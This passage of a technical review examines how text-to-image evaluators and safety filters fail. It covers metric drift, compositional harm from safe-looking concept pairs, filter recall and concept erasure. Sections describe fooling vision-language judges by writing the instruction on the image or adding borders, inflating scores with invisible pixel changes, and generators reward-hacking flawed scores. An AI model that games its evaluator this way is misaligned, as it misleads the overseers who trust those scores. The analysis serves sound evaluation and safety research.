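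Saxon and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore, which needs far less computing power, is often good enough. The ordering results support this for natural errors, where the question-based metrics have at most a small lead. Saxon and colleagues also note that the ordering score puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage, because it penalises a metric for giving slightly different scores to images with the same number of errors.

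The separation results are less convincing. The formula ignores direction, so a metric gets credit for separating two groups even if it puts them in the wrong order. It also favours scores with many decimal places. If two groups contain one image each, CLIPScore will almost always give them different scores, which counts as perfect separation, whereas a metric based on a few yes/no questions can easily give them the same score. CLIPScore's lead on this measure may be largely due to the formula.

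In T2IScoreScore, TIFA was less robust to the choice of VQA model than Hu and colleagues reported in 2023. Its ordering score was between 71.0 and 77.9 with six of the VQA set-ups, which fits their claim, but only 38.7 with a model called Fuyu. The Davidsonian method's score fell to 29.5 with Fuyu.

The totals also depend partly on chance, because image generators start from random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so the same prompt can produce a better or worse image with a different seed. Zhang and Wan ran four generators on 1,000 prompts with three seeds. The Davidsonian method ranked PixArt-Sigma above Stable Diffusion XL with two of the seeds and below it with the third. The order of two models also changed with the seed under CLIPScore, while the VQAScore ranking stayed the same. Zhang and Wan see these changes as a reason to distrust the Davidsonian method and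 CLIPScore. But PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion XL may be about equally good, since their Davidsonian scores never differed by more than one point. If so, the mistake is to publish a ranking based on a single seed.

They also found that a statistically significant lead can mean little for a user. In one run, PixArt-Sigma had an average VQAScore of 87.16 and Stable Diffusion XL had 86.01, a significant difference. But PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the prompts, against 50% for Stable Diffusion XL, and led on average because its winning margins were larger. Even with an average lead of about 4.5 points, Stable Diffusion 3 beat Stable Diffusion XL on only 60% of the prompts.

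### Evaluators that fall behind

An evaluator can be accurate when it is released and later become unreliable without any change to its code. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and their main example is *GenEval* (2023), a popular set of 553 prompts.

GenEval uses an object detector instead of a VQA model. The detector, trained on MSCOCO photographs, draws a box around each object it recognises. The program counts the boxes, uses CLIP to classify the colour inside them and compares their coordinates to determine positions. This method has some built-in weaknesses. For example, an image of a suitcase under a table may fail because the two boxes overlap too much. Still, at its release GenEval agreed with human judges on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the judges were unanimous.

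Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators. Three people judged each image, and the team collected 23,226 judgements in total. The table shows results for five of the generators on the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
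| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

People ranked Gemini first of the eight models, while GenEval ranked it below both Qwen-Image and Bagel. This seems to be because newer models draw objects differently from the MSCOCO photographs used to train GenEval's detector. Dining tables in those photographs are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector found no dining table in Bagel's picture of one.

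The drift also hid how easy the benchmark had become. After a language model added detail to the prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators to be correct.

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts and a new metric, Soft-TIFA. For each atom, a VQA model gives the probability of the expected answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are correct, and the geometric mean is a score for the whole prompt.

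Kamath and colleagues measured how often each metric scores a fully correct image above a flawed one (AUROC). With the VQA model Qwen3-VL-8B, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. Soft-TIFA's gains are modest, and the test uses prompts for which they designed it.

The geometric mean can give a good ordering and still be a poor estimate of how many images are correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of the images correct. This is partly because one clear failure among many successes lowers it too little. If nine atoms have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.05, the geometric mean is still 0.74, although a person would count the image as wrong. The arithmetic mean was much closer to its human counterpart, at 82.8% against 84.4%.

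Soft-TIFA may also stay accurate for longer as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues ran it and VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen VQA model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore lost more accuracy than Soft-TIFA on images from generators newer than the VQA model. They suggest that small questions are less sensitive to changes in how images look, but warn that Soft-TIFA could also lose accuracy over a longer period.

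### Errors that someone can exploit

Missing questions, the bias towards "yes", changes of seed and benchmark drift all affect scores even when nobody is trying to cheat. Other weaknesses do little harm unless someone exploits them. Zhang and Wan added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, a change too small to see. This moved an image's Davidsonian score by 3.09 points on average and by as much as 50, and its VQAScore by 0.44 on average and by as much as 10.36. Over many images, such changes may largely cancel out, but a person who tried many invisible changes and kept the best result could raise a score on purpose.

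Visible changes can also fool a judge. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language judges that give one overall score for how well an image matches its instruction. They generated 500 images, many from altered instructions so that they would match the original ones imperfectly, and then edited the images in ways that did not improve the match. The edits included brightening the image, adding a black border, drawing boxes around the objects and writing the instruction across the picture. The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, where the effects were among the largest.

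| Judge | Original | Brighter | Instruction written on image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Writing the instruction on the image was the most reliable trick. It raised the average score for every judge in every image category, although a careful human judge might well deduct marks for the unwanted text.

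The evidence for the other edits is more mixed. Hwang and colleagues count an edit as successful if it raises the average score, however slightly. By this standard, 67.65% of the combinations of edit and image category succeeded against GPT-4o and 64.71% against GPT-4o-mini. Edits with no real effect would succeed about half the time by chance.

Telling the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to disregard superficial changes did not help much. A black border raised the scores it gave by 10.4% under normal instructions and by 10.1% with the warning. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the border's effect to 7.4%, but boxes around objects went from lowering the scores by 1.0% to raising them by 4.1%.

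These judges gave overall scores, so the results do not show how the same edits would affect TIFA or the Davidsonian method. Asking many small questions might even make some tricks easier, since writing the word "hat" on a picture could be enough to get a false "yes" to "is there a hat?"

### When the score becomes the goal

Such weaknesses can surface during training without a human adversary. Reinforcement learning rewards a generator for its highest-scoring images, and if the score contains errors, the evaluator will have overrated some of them. The generator may then learn to raise its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose, which is called reward hacking.

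Even rare errors are a problem because the training selects for them. Suppose all eight of a generator's images for a hard prompt are wrong, and the evaluator accepts 5% of wrong images. The chance that it accepts at least one of the eight is about 34%. The generator then learns from that image as if it were correct. If the evaluator gives higher scores to bright images or visible text, the same process can gradually make all images brighter or fill them with text.

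A higher score after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the images are more faithful to their prompts. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score by 11 points on a 100-point scale by training it with a graded score. For the same model, GenEval differs from human judgement by about as much (10.1 points). Some of the improvement could come from more faithful images, and some from images that GenEval's detector recognises more easily. Separating the two would require human ratings or a different evaluator.

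*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on self-improving generators, reports Soft-TIFA scores on GenEval 2 from both the official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and InternVL3.5-38B, a larger model from another family. Both models answer the same questions, and the same formulas combine their answers, so any difference between the scores comes from the answers. If training raises only the official judge's score, the generator has probably learned that judge's quirks, whereas a real improvement is more likely if both scores rise.

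A second judge cannot reveal a missing question, because both judges answer the same list, and both may be biased towards "yes". It also cannot detect a recurring style that the prompt does not mention, such as golden evening light in every picture. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* therefore uses InternVL3.5-38B to answer four more yes/no questions about every image, which test for unrequested visual styles whatever the prompt says. Its final evaluation also averages scores over four images per prompt, each from a different seed, which reduces the effect of chance.

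### Evaluators in 2026

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the same problems in current evaluators. Detectors still struggle with artistic styles, systems made of several models accumulate the errors of each part, and distorted images can score higher than good ones. The paper proposes a single small model that writes its own questions and rates each answer from 1 to 5. Some questions are about the prompt, and a separate set is about image quality. To write the quality questions, the model first lists the objects in the image and the relations between them, so it can detect a dog with five legs even when the prompt doesn't mention the number of legs.

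Marjit and colleagues trained two versions of their evaluator on 250,000 examples from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. They report that it matches human judgments better overall than earlier evaluators across 11 benchmarks. The training used no human ratings, so the evaluator is easy to extend to new generators, but it can also learn the larger model's mistakes.

DynEval learned from a Qwen3-VL model, and the official judge for GenEval 2 is a smaller Qwen3-VL model. The two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement about an image is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different families.

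## Why can every part pass when the whole is harmful?

More accurate VQA models would remove many of the errors that make alignment scores unreliable, but they would not solve the problem of split requests, because each part is harmless on its own.

### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues define compositional harm with a function *F* that equals 1 for anything safe and 0 for anything unsafe. A request contains a set *V* of concepts, *v₁* to *vₙ*, and *G(V)* is the image that the system makes from all of them. The harm is compositional if

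*F(v₁) = 1, F(v₂) = 1, …, F(vₙ) = 1, but F(G(V)) = 0*

The child at the gambling machine is one example. *F* is an ideal that stands for platform policies and human judgement. No program computes it exactly, and people with different policies can disagree about which cases fit the definition.

Zhang and colleagues count an image as harmful only if it also shows every concept in *V*. If the generator leaves out the gambling machine, they don't count the image, even if something else is wrong with it.

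Zhang and colleagues' test set contains only pairs of concepts, but they also describe harmful combinations of three and four everyday elements. For these larger groups, the formula is slightly too loose. If we add a potted plant to the child and the gambling machine, the group still fits the formula because each concept is safe alone and the picture is harmful, even though the plant contributes nothing to the harm. A stricter definition, which they don't give, would also require every smaller group to be safe, so that removing any one element would remove the harm.

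### Why no combining rule is enough

Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector can correctly recognise each concept as safe and still miss what the combination means. They support this with experiments. A short argument, which is not in their paper, shows that the problem is unavoidable for any evaluator that works only from verdicts on parts:

1. The evaluator judges each part separately as acceptable or not, and a rule turns the list of verdicts into a result. The rule may be an average, a minimum or a large neural network, but it receives nothing except the list.
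2. If two scenes produce the same list, the rule treats them the same way.
3. A harmful scene and a harmless one can produce the same list.
4. The rule therefore gets at least one of the two wrong.

Only step 3 needs evidence, and a mild example is enough. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses the caption "love the way you smell today". The caption is friendly and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult. If the photograph shows roses instead, the caption is a compliment.

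| | Skunk picture | Roses picture |
|---|---|---|
| Caption alone | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Picture alone | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Caption and picture together | Insulting | Friendly |

The rule receives "acceptable, acceptable" in both cases. It can approve both and miss the insult, or block both and so block the compliment too. On a test made up only of such pairs, recall would always equal the false-positive rate, so the evaluator would do no better than chance. More accurate verdicts on the parts would not help, because all four are already correct.

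An evaluator could give each part a risk score instead of a plain verdict. If the skunk scored 0.2 and the roses 0.01, the two lists would differ, and a rule could block only the insult. Another example from Kiela and colleagues shows why this doesn't work in general. "Look how many people love you" is mean with a picture of a tumbleweed and kind with a picture of a crowd. If "hate" replaces "love", the message is harmless with the tumbleweed. We can add the fourth pair, the "hate" caption with the crowd, which is mean, so each caption and each picture appears in one mean pair and one harmless pair.

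The tumbleweed has to be the riskier picture with the "love" caption, but the crowd has to be riskier with the "hate" caption, and no fixed scores for the two pictures can satisfy both. So any rule in which raising one part's risk score can never lower the overall risk will fail, including averages, products, minimums and maximums. A more complicated rule could succeed only by using the scores to identify the caption and picture, which means it would be judging the combination.

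Kiela and colleagues tested a similar problem using memes. Their data included harmless versions of hateful memes, made by changing only the caption or only the picture. A text-only model classified 62.8% of the test memes correctly, and averaging its scores with an image model's raised accuracy only to 63.2%. The best model that processed captions and pictures together reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. However, one joint model that used the same type of image features as the averaging method reached only 62.8%, so receiving the whole meme makes a correct answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. The models are from 2020, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

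A test can hide the problem if models can guess the correct answer from the parts separately. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined HoliSafe, a benchmark that includes requests and pictures that are safe separately but may be unsafe together. On 1,400 such cases, seven of fourteen models ranked harm more accurately from the request text alone than from the full scene. An evaluator that checks each part separately could therefore score well on this benchmark without detecting any harmful combinations.

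### Why prompt alignment offers no protection

An alignment score cannot detect the harm that checks on each part miss, because it is highest when the picture faithfully shows the harmful combination. A picture of a child alone is harmless but would score lower, because it satisfies only one of the three statements about the child at the gambling machine. An app that made four pictures and kept the highest-scoring one would therefore tend to choose a harmful one.

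The definitions of Zhang and colleagues make the connection exact. Although they don't write out the following product, it follows directly from their measures:

*share of harmful images = share that show every concept × share of those that are harmful*

FLUX.1 made harmful images about 2.4 times as often as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its greater ability to draw both concepts accounts for a factor of about 2.1, leaving a factor of only about 1.15.

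### Questions about relations

A good objection to this argument is that some alignment metrics do more than list objects. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, for example, turns a prompt into linked yes/no questions, and relations made up 24.3% of the units that people annotated in 160 prompts.

Two pictures can each show a child, a woman and a gambling machine. In the first, the child plays the machine while the woman watches, and in the second they swap roles. Only the first picture breaks a rule against showing minors gambling. The objects are the same in both, but an evaluator can tell the pictures apart if it receives the answer to "is the child playing the machine?" for each one.

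Relations between objects contain information that a list of the objects leaves out. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) describes laboratory scenes as graphs, with entries such as gloves lying on a clean surface. People judged that 85.0% of the images generated from these graphs matched the intended scenario, compared with 35.0% of those generated from ordinary captions.

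But a question about a relation only establishes whether the relation is present, not what it implies. Someone who doesn't know that used gloves can carry chemicals would see nothing wrong with used gloves on a clean surface.

The design of the questions also excludes implications. Cho and colleagues require the questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, and want to leave out details that nobody can check visually, such as whether an enclosure belongs to the giraffes standing in it. A question about whether a picture makes gambling look suitable for children would break both requirements. Visible relations were also harder to check than objects. PaLI, the best of their VQA models, matched people's answers on 77.2% of questions about relations and 83.0% of questions about objects.

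Relations don't help with the skunk example. The caption appears above an animal in one picture and above flowers in the other, and "insults" is not a visible relation in either.

*Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) separates literal content from associations. Its first check uses only the entities and relations in a picture and its text, and the instructions forbid any inference. The check can flag a bottle of bleach with the text "drink it", but it must treat a knife in a kitchen as a cooking tool unless the text indicates otherwise. The method adds associations in a separate step because the literal relations are not enough on their own.

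### Asking about every combination

A developer might try to fix the evaluator by asking about every combination of elements. Ten elements form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more, where the subtraction removes the ten single elements and the empty group. Twenty elements form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups of two or more.

Asking more questions also increases false alarms. Suppose that each question has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless picture and that the errors are independent. With 45 questions, the evaluator would flag 36% of harmless pictures, and with 1,013 it would flag almost all of them. Keeping the overall rate at 5% with 1,013 questions would require each question to wrongly flag only about one harmless picture in 20,000.

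Asking only about pairs of elements would take less work, but it would miss harm that needs three. Even asking about the child, the woman and the machine together doesn't establish who is playing. Extra elements can also make a picture harmless. A child at a gambling machine may be acceptable on a poster that warns parents about gambling, so the verdict on the whole poster has to override the verdict on the child and the machine alone.

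One of the 1,013 groups contains all ten elements. If a judge can reliably decide whether that group is harmful as it appears in the picture, the developer doesn't need to ask about the other 1,012 to detect harm, though asking might help explain which elements cause it.

The judge needs knowledge that isn't in the picture. Zhang and colleagues note that a new meme or a change in social context can make a previously safe combination harmful, so nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. To reduce their own cultural blind spots, they had a language model propose combinations from the viewpoints of people of different occupations, faiths, ethnic groups, ages and genders, and they kept 51 pairs.

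*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives an example in which the meaning depends on a stereotype. A caption about a "blast" means a good time when the picture shows friends dancing at a concert, but becomes a racist joke about explosions when the picture shows a man in traditional dress. A judge that fails to detect the stereotype would classify both pictures as harmless, while one that applies it too readily might flag ordinary photographs of people in traditional dress.

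A judge also needs to know the rules. Under the definition that Kiela and colleagues used, attacking a terrorist organisation is not hate speech, but comparing an ethnic group to one is. In the gambling example, a judge might have to know whether the machine pays out money and whether the picture will appear in an advertisement or a school lesson, which the image alone may not show.

### Judge the whole or change the rule

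One way to address this is to give the judge the complete prompt together with the finished picture, or with all the pictures if the harm depends on several. The judge can then assess how the parts relate and what they imply, although it may still be wrong.

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on 287 harmful sets of individually harmless images and 287 harmless sets. Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety checks, detected only 5.6% of the harmful sets. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, detected 75.6% and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless sets. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 94.1% of the harmful sets but classified only 67.2% of the harmless ones as safe.

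Lv and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to flag too much, but their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. The model's precision of 85.17% implies about 47 false alarms, or 16.4% of the harmless sets, so it apparently gave no valid verdict on about 47 others. Both general models also helped label the data, which may have inflated their results compared with independently labelled images.

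*From Concepts to Interactions* (2026) presents a method that aims to build knowledge of combinations into the generation process by learning risk from a whole graph of concepts. However, its evaluation counts images as unsafe when NudeNet detects nudity or Q16 detects violence or gore. A lower rate of unsafe images would not show whether the method can prevent a picture of a child gambling, which contains none of these.

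The other solution is to write the harmful combination into the rule. An evaluator can ask separately whether a person is a child, whether a machine is for gambling and whether that child is playing it, then flag the picture only if all three answers are "yes". This is consistent with the argument about verdicts on parts, because the answers are facts about the picture and the rule specifies that they are harmful together. But this approach can only catch combinations that someone has thought of.

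Some rules also leave the hardest judgement to the evaluator. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of risky prompts with reasons for each risk, describes one type of robbery image as people with masks or weapons in shops or similar places "in a way that implies robbery or intimidation". An evaluator can check for the mask and the shop separately, but it has to judge the whole picture to decide whether a masked person is robbing the shop or buying sweets on Halloween.

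## How much harm is missed when it is split within one prompt?

When a user splits a request within one prompt, the safety filter still receives the whole request, so its misses come from misjudging it. Most of the evidence on how often filters and generators fail in this case comes from one benchmark, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced in April in *TwoHamsters*. They later revised the paper under the title *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. The April version covers 10 image models and about 17,500 prompts, and the revision covers 13 models and about 20,000 prompts.

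### Building the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues based their risk categories on the policies of commercial image services, then looked for pairs of harmless concepts that would break those policies when combined. Of the 51 pairs in the revision, 14 concern hate speech, 12 violence or physical harm, 9 regulated goods and restricted activities, 8 disasters and other societal harm, 5 sexual content and 3 harassment.

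Some prompts came from existing datasets, and the language model Qwen-Flash wrote others in sets of three. For the child and the arcade, one prompt would combine the two in a way that expresses the risk, a second would describe only the child, and a third only the arcade. A list of banned words kept out openly violent or illegal terms, so that the harm would come from the combination alone.

More than 100,000 candidate prompts then went through three checks:

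1. A program compared the prompts for each pair and dropped near-duplicates.
2. FLUX.1 generated pictures from the prompts, and CLIP checked what they showed. A combined prompt stayed only if its picture showed both concepts about as clearly as pictures of each concept alone.
3. Two reviewers independently checked the label and a written explanation of the harm, and a committee settled disagreements. This step removed about 5% of the samples.

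That left 5,851 combined prompts. Adding two single-concept prompts for each brings the total to 17,553, which matches the April version. The revision gives a total of 20,073, but the counts it lists add up to 19,573.

The human review should have removed many mistakes, but the labels are still not neutral. The researchers did all the manual annotation themselves, and some of their pairs are mild, such as a child with a clown and a city in a sandstorm (both listed as societal harm) or a student with a worn-out backpack (listed as harassment). Many people would see nothing wrong with such pictures unless the scene made the threat or insult clear.

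### Safety through poor drawing

The revision reports three rates for each model. Suppose a model makes *N* pictures from the combined prompts, *A* of them show both concepts, and *H* of those *A* are harmful.

- The unsafe alignment rate (UAR) is *A ÷ N*, the share of pictures that show both concepts.
- The defence rate (MDR) is *1 − H ÷ N*, the share of all pictures that avoid the harmful combination.
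- The conditional defence rate (CMDR) is *1 − H ÷ A*, the share of pictures with both concepts that are harmless anyway.

Since *H ÷ N* equals *(A ÷ N) × (H ÷ A)*, the rates are linked:

*MDR = 1 − UAR × (1 − CMDR)*

The formula reproduces the published defence rates of an old model and a much stronger one.

| Model | UAR | CMDR | Harmful pictures, UAR × (1 − CMDR) | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 14.67% | 41.46% | 58.54% |
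| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 0.93% | 98.43% | 1.57% |

Like version 1.5, Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safer mostly because it often fails to draw both concepts. At least one concept is missing from 51.41% of its pictures, which all count as successful defences. Only another 7.13% show both concepts and are harmless. If the model had drawn both concepts as often as FLUX.1, and the share of those pictures that were harmful had stayed the same, its defence rate would have been 15.2%.

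Even the conditional rate may reflect a generator's errors rather than its safety. If the prompt has the child playing the gambling machine, a weak generator might draw the child standing next to it. The picture would show both concepts and be harmless, but only because the generator got the relation wrong.

The April version also reports how often each model correctly draws a single concept when the prompt asks for nothing else. Across the ten models, the Spearman correlation between this rate and the defence rate works out at −0.94. Janus-Pro is newer than FLUX.1 but worse at drawing single concepts (90.90% against 99.56%), and its defence rate was higher (19.01% against 0.48%). The defence rate seems to follow drawing ability more closely than the age of the model.

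The selection of prompts makes FLUX.1 look better at drawing both concepts, and therefore less safe. Prompts that it could not draw properly were removed before the test began, so its UAR of close to 100% is partly a result of the selection. The broader finding doesn't depend on FLUX.1, though. In the April version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4, whose pictures were not used for the selection, had defence rates of 3.45% and 3.28%.

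The way the prompts were written also limits what the rates mean. Qwen-Flash had instructions to make the two concepts interact in a way that expresses the risk, so a faithful picture should be harmful. The results therefore show what happens when someone asks for a harmful combination in innocent words, but not how often a parent who asks for a picture of a family day out at an arcade would get something objectionable.

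Defence rates also differ widely between pairs. Averaged over the models, the rate was near zero for flames at Notre-Dame, while flames at a school were among the best-defended pairs. This gap seems more likely to come from how recognisably the generators draw the two buildings, or how the evaluator classifies them, than from generators having learned to avoid one burning building and not the other.

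### The evaluator behind the rates

Nearly all these rates come from one automatic evaluator, MCCU-ViT, which Zhang and colleagues trained for the purpose. A CLIP image encoder with fixed weights turns each picture into numbers. Two small classifiers use those numbers to identify the concepts, and a third uses them to assess safety.

Appendix B of the revision compares the evaluator with three experts, who rated 1,000 images from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). Half the images came from TwoHamsters and half from HarmfulCmb, an earlier dataset whose combinations were new to MCCU-ViT.

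| Images | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TwoHamsters (500) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| HarmfulCmb (500) | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The appendix's conclusion that MCCU-ViT can effectively replace human annotators is reasonable for the pairs in the evaluator's training data but too strong for other combinations. For those, its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

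It is also unclear what the evaluator learned. The April version reports that the safety classifier alone was right only about 80% of the time, while the concept classifiers were right over 98% of the time. The system therefore prioritized the concepts. When it was confident that both were present, it took the safety label for that pair from the taxonomy. Such an evaluator would be as likely to flag a child walking past an arcade as a child gambling in one.

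The revision only briefly describes how the evaluator combines the three outputs, so it isn't clear how much of this lookup remains. FLUX.1's conditional defence rate of 0.93% could therefore mean that nearly all the pictures were harmful, or that the evaluator treated the presence of both concepts as harm in itself. People could settle this by judging a sample of FLUX.1's pictures without knowing the prompts.

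The defence rates also changed between the two versions, from 40.91% to 58.54% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.48% to 1.57% for FLUX.1, although the generators were the same. FLUX.1's rate is far lower in both versions, so the finding that it is more exposed looks reliable. The exact rate for a weak generator evidently depends a good deal on how the team set up the evaluation.

### What the filters caught

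Zhang and colleagues then tested existing safety filters on the pictures and prompts. The table gives the filters' recall in the revised version. The ensemble combines several filters.

| Filter | Input | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Image | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21.46% |
| LlavaGuard | Image | 46.86% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.93% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% |
| Ensemble | Combined | 92.10% |

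Stable Diffusion's filter missed every harmful picture, but its makers built it mainly to catch sexual images. Zhang and colleagues stress in the April version that the results illustrate what their benchmark covers, not how the filters perform in practice. The filters are small classifiers or specially trained vision-language models, and none had been trained on these pairs. They are much simpler than the reasoning model OpenAI describes for its image service.

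The April version breaks recall down by category, and the differences suggest what the filters respond to.

| Category | Q16 | LlavaGuard | NSFW-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 92.23% | 75.73% | 88.35% |
| Self-harm | 88.03% | 76.07% | 64.96% |
| Illegal acts | 58.42% | 49.82% | 73.84% |
| Hate | 47.08% | 28.40% | 98.05% |
| Humiliation | 31.76% | 42.35% | 77.65% |
| Sexual content | 8.44% | 9.74% | 76.62% |

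Q16 and LlavaGuard did best on violence and self-harm, where many of the pairs include a visibly dangerous object such as a knife. They may have reacted only to the object, in which case they would also flag a picture of a cook chopping onions. They did worst on sexual innuendo made from everyday items, which contains no nudity to detect.

The text filter, NSFW-T, has a suspiciously high recall on hate (98.05%) for a classifier that was not trained on these combinations. In the April version, six of the seven hate pairs name an ethnic or religious group. NSFW-T might be detecting the insults, or it might tend to flag any prompt that mentions such groups. Recall can't distinguish these explanations, so we need the false-positive rate.

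The paper doesn't state that rate, but we can work it out from the accuracy and recall in its table of results. Those figures imply that 7.88% of the test images are harmless, or about one for every 11.7 harmful ones. For any filter,

*accuracy = 0.9212 × recall + 0.0788 × (1 − false-positive rate)*

With a recall of 83.07%, NSFW-T would have an accuracy of 84.4% if it raised no false alarms. Its reported accuracy is just under 2.8 points lower. Harmless cases make up 7.88% of the total, so NSFW-T must have wrongly flagged about 35% of them. The ensemble would have an accuracy of 92.7% with no false alarms, and its reported accuracy is lower by about the same amount, so its false-positive rate is also about 35%.

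This is a rough estimate. If the test set contains a fifth of the combined prompts, as the split in the April version suggests, it has only about 100 harmless cases. The true rate could then be between about 26% and 44% from sampling error alone.

Even the low end of that range would make the filter hard to use. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a false-positive rate of 35% would give NSFW-T a precision of about 2%, compared with about 96.5% in the benchmark.

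The choice of harmless cases matters as much as their number. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any harmless scenes made from the same pairs, such as a child eating ice cream in an arcade without gambling machines. Without such scenes, a filter could score very well by memorising the 51 pairs.

*FVH-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for pictures whose harm lies in how people might use them, has somewhat closer controls. Its 200 harmless images take the same forms as the harmful ones, including guides, notices, comics and interfaces, so a filter can't separate the two groups by layout alone. Controls for compositional harm would also need to show the same objects as the harmful images.

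### Training a filter on the combinations

Zhang and colleagues argue that the filters fail because they lack suitable training data, not because of their design. To test this, they trained MultiHeaded further on the benchmark. Its recall rose from 21.46% to 90.56% on pairs in the training data, and it reached 68.26% on pairs that were not.

The gain on unseen pairs suggests that the filter learned something more general than a list of the training pairs. But it still missed almost a third of the harmful pictures with unseen pairs, compared with under a tenth for familiar pairs. Part of the gain could also come from the filter flagging more images of all kinds, harmful or not. If the training images had the same mix as the test images, a classifier that flagged every image would have been right about 92% of the time. Testing the filter on harmless scenes with the unseen pairs would show how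 much of the 68.26% comes from telling harmful pictures apart from harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how CLIP represents the pictures, since many generators and filters rely on it. They plotted each picture's embedding, the list of numbers CLIP produces for it, in two dimensions. Pictures of a harmful combination fell between the clusters for its two harmless concepts. These pictures' embeddings were also closer to those of their prompts than to those of texts naming the category of harm.

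The map fits the idea that a picture of a child in an arcade resembles pictures of children and pictures of arcades more than anything overtly harmful. The comparison with the texts is weaker evidence. A picture is usually closer to its own detailed description than to a general label such as "violence", so openly violent pictures might well give the same result.

CLIP also retains the information that a filter needs. MCCU-ViT uses a CLIP encoder with fixed weights, and in the April version it recognised 99.49% of the harmful pictures in the test set. This supports the argument about training data, at least for detecting which concepts are present.

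To study the generator, FLUX.1, Zhang and colleagues mapped its attention, which determines how strongly each word influences each region of an image. Words for visible things, such as "beer", matched the right regions, but words for the harm did not match the area covered by the two concepts together. They conclude that FLUX.1 does not understand the harmful combination as a whole.

A few attention maps are not enough to support that conclusion. An abstract word like "stereotype" has no natural outline in a picture, so even a model that represented the idea well might produce a scattered map. The defence rates are better evidence that FLUX.1 doesn't act on any such understanding.

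### Erasing a combination from the generator

Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. This suits concepts that nobody should be able to request, but erasing "child" or "arcade" to prevent pictures of children gambling would ruin many ordinary pictures. The method has to suppress the combination while still letting the generator draw each concept separately.

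In the April version, Zhang and colleagues tried nine methods on Stable Diffusion XL with four pairs. Some methods were simple, such as adding a system prompt, and others changed the model's weights. The table shows results for two of the pairs, a sexual innuendo and a racist stereotype about food. "Parts kept" is the share of single-concept prompts for which the model still draws the concept.

| Method | Innuendo: defence rate | Innuendo: parts kept | Stereotype: defence rate | Stereotype: parts kept |
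|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.00% | 95.36% | 0.41% | 99.18% |
| RECE | 13.06% | 95.02% | 0.82% | 99.59% |
| ESD | 32.65% | 89.86% | 8.20% | 98.36% |
| UCE | 66.32% | 89.52% | 1.64% | 99.18% |
| KSCU | 35.74% | 86.60% | 24.18% | 96.31% |
| COGFD | 14.43% | 93.99% | 74.18% | 95.70% |

UCE worked fairly well on the innuendo and hardly at all on the stereotype. COGFD, which was designed for combinations, did the reverse. None of the nine methods reached a defence rate of 50% on more than one of the four pairs, so a developer would need to test any of them on a new pair before relying on it.

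The utility losses for these methods are milder than the "catastrophic decline in utility" that the April version attributes to effective erasure. The largest loss in the table is 8.76 points, for KSCU on the innuendo, and COGFD blocked most of the stereotype pictures while losing 3.48 points. However, the results may depend heavily on settings. RECE loses the most utility in the revised version's table, but KSCU does according to the accompanying text.

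Zhang and colleagues propose that future methods make concepts independent, so that the presence of one does not make the other more likely. This would help with a generator that added gambling machines to pictures of children unasked. But the prompts in TwoHamsters include both concepts, and a generator with fully independent concepts could still draw both on request. To block such a prompt, the generator would have to treat the combination differently from its parts.

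### What erasure costs harmless pictures

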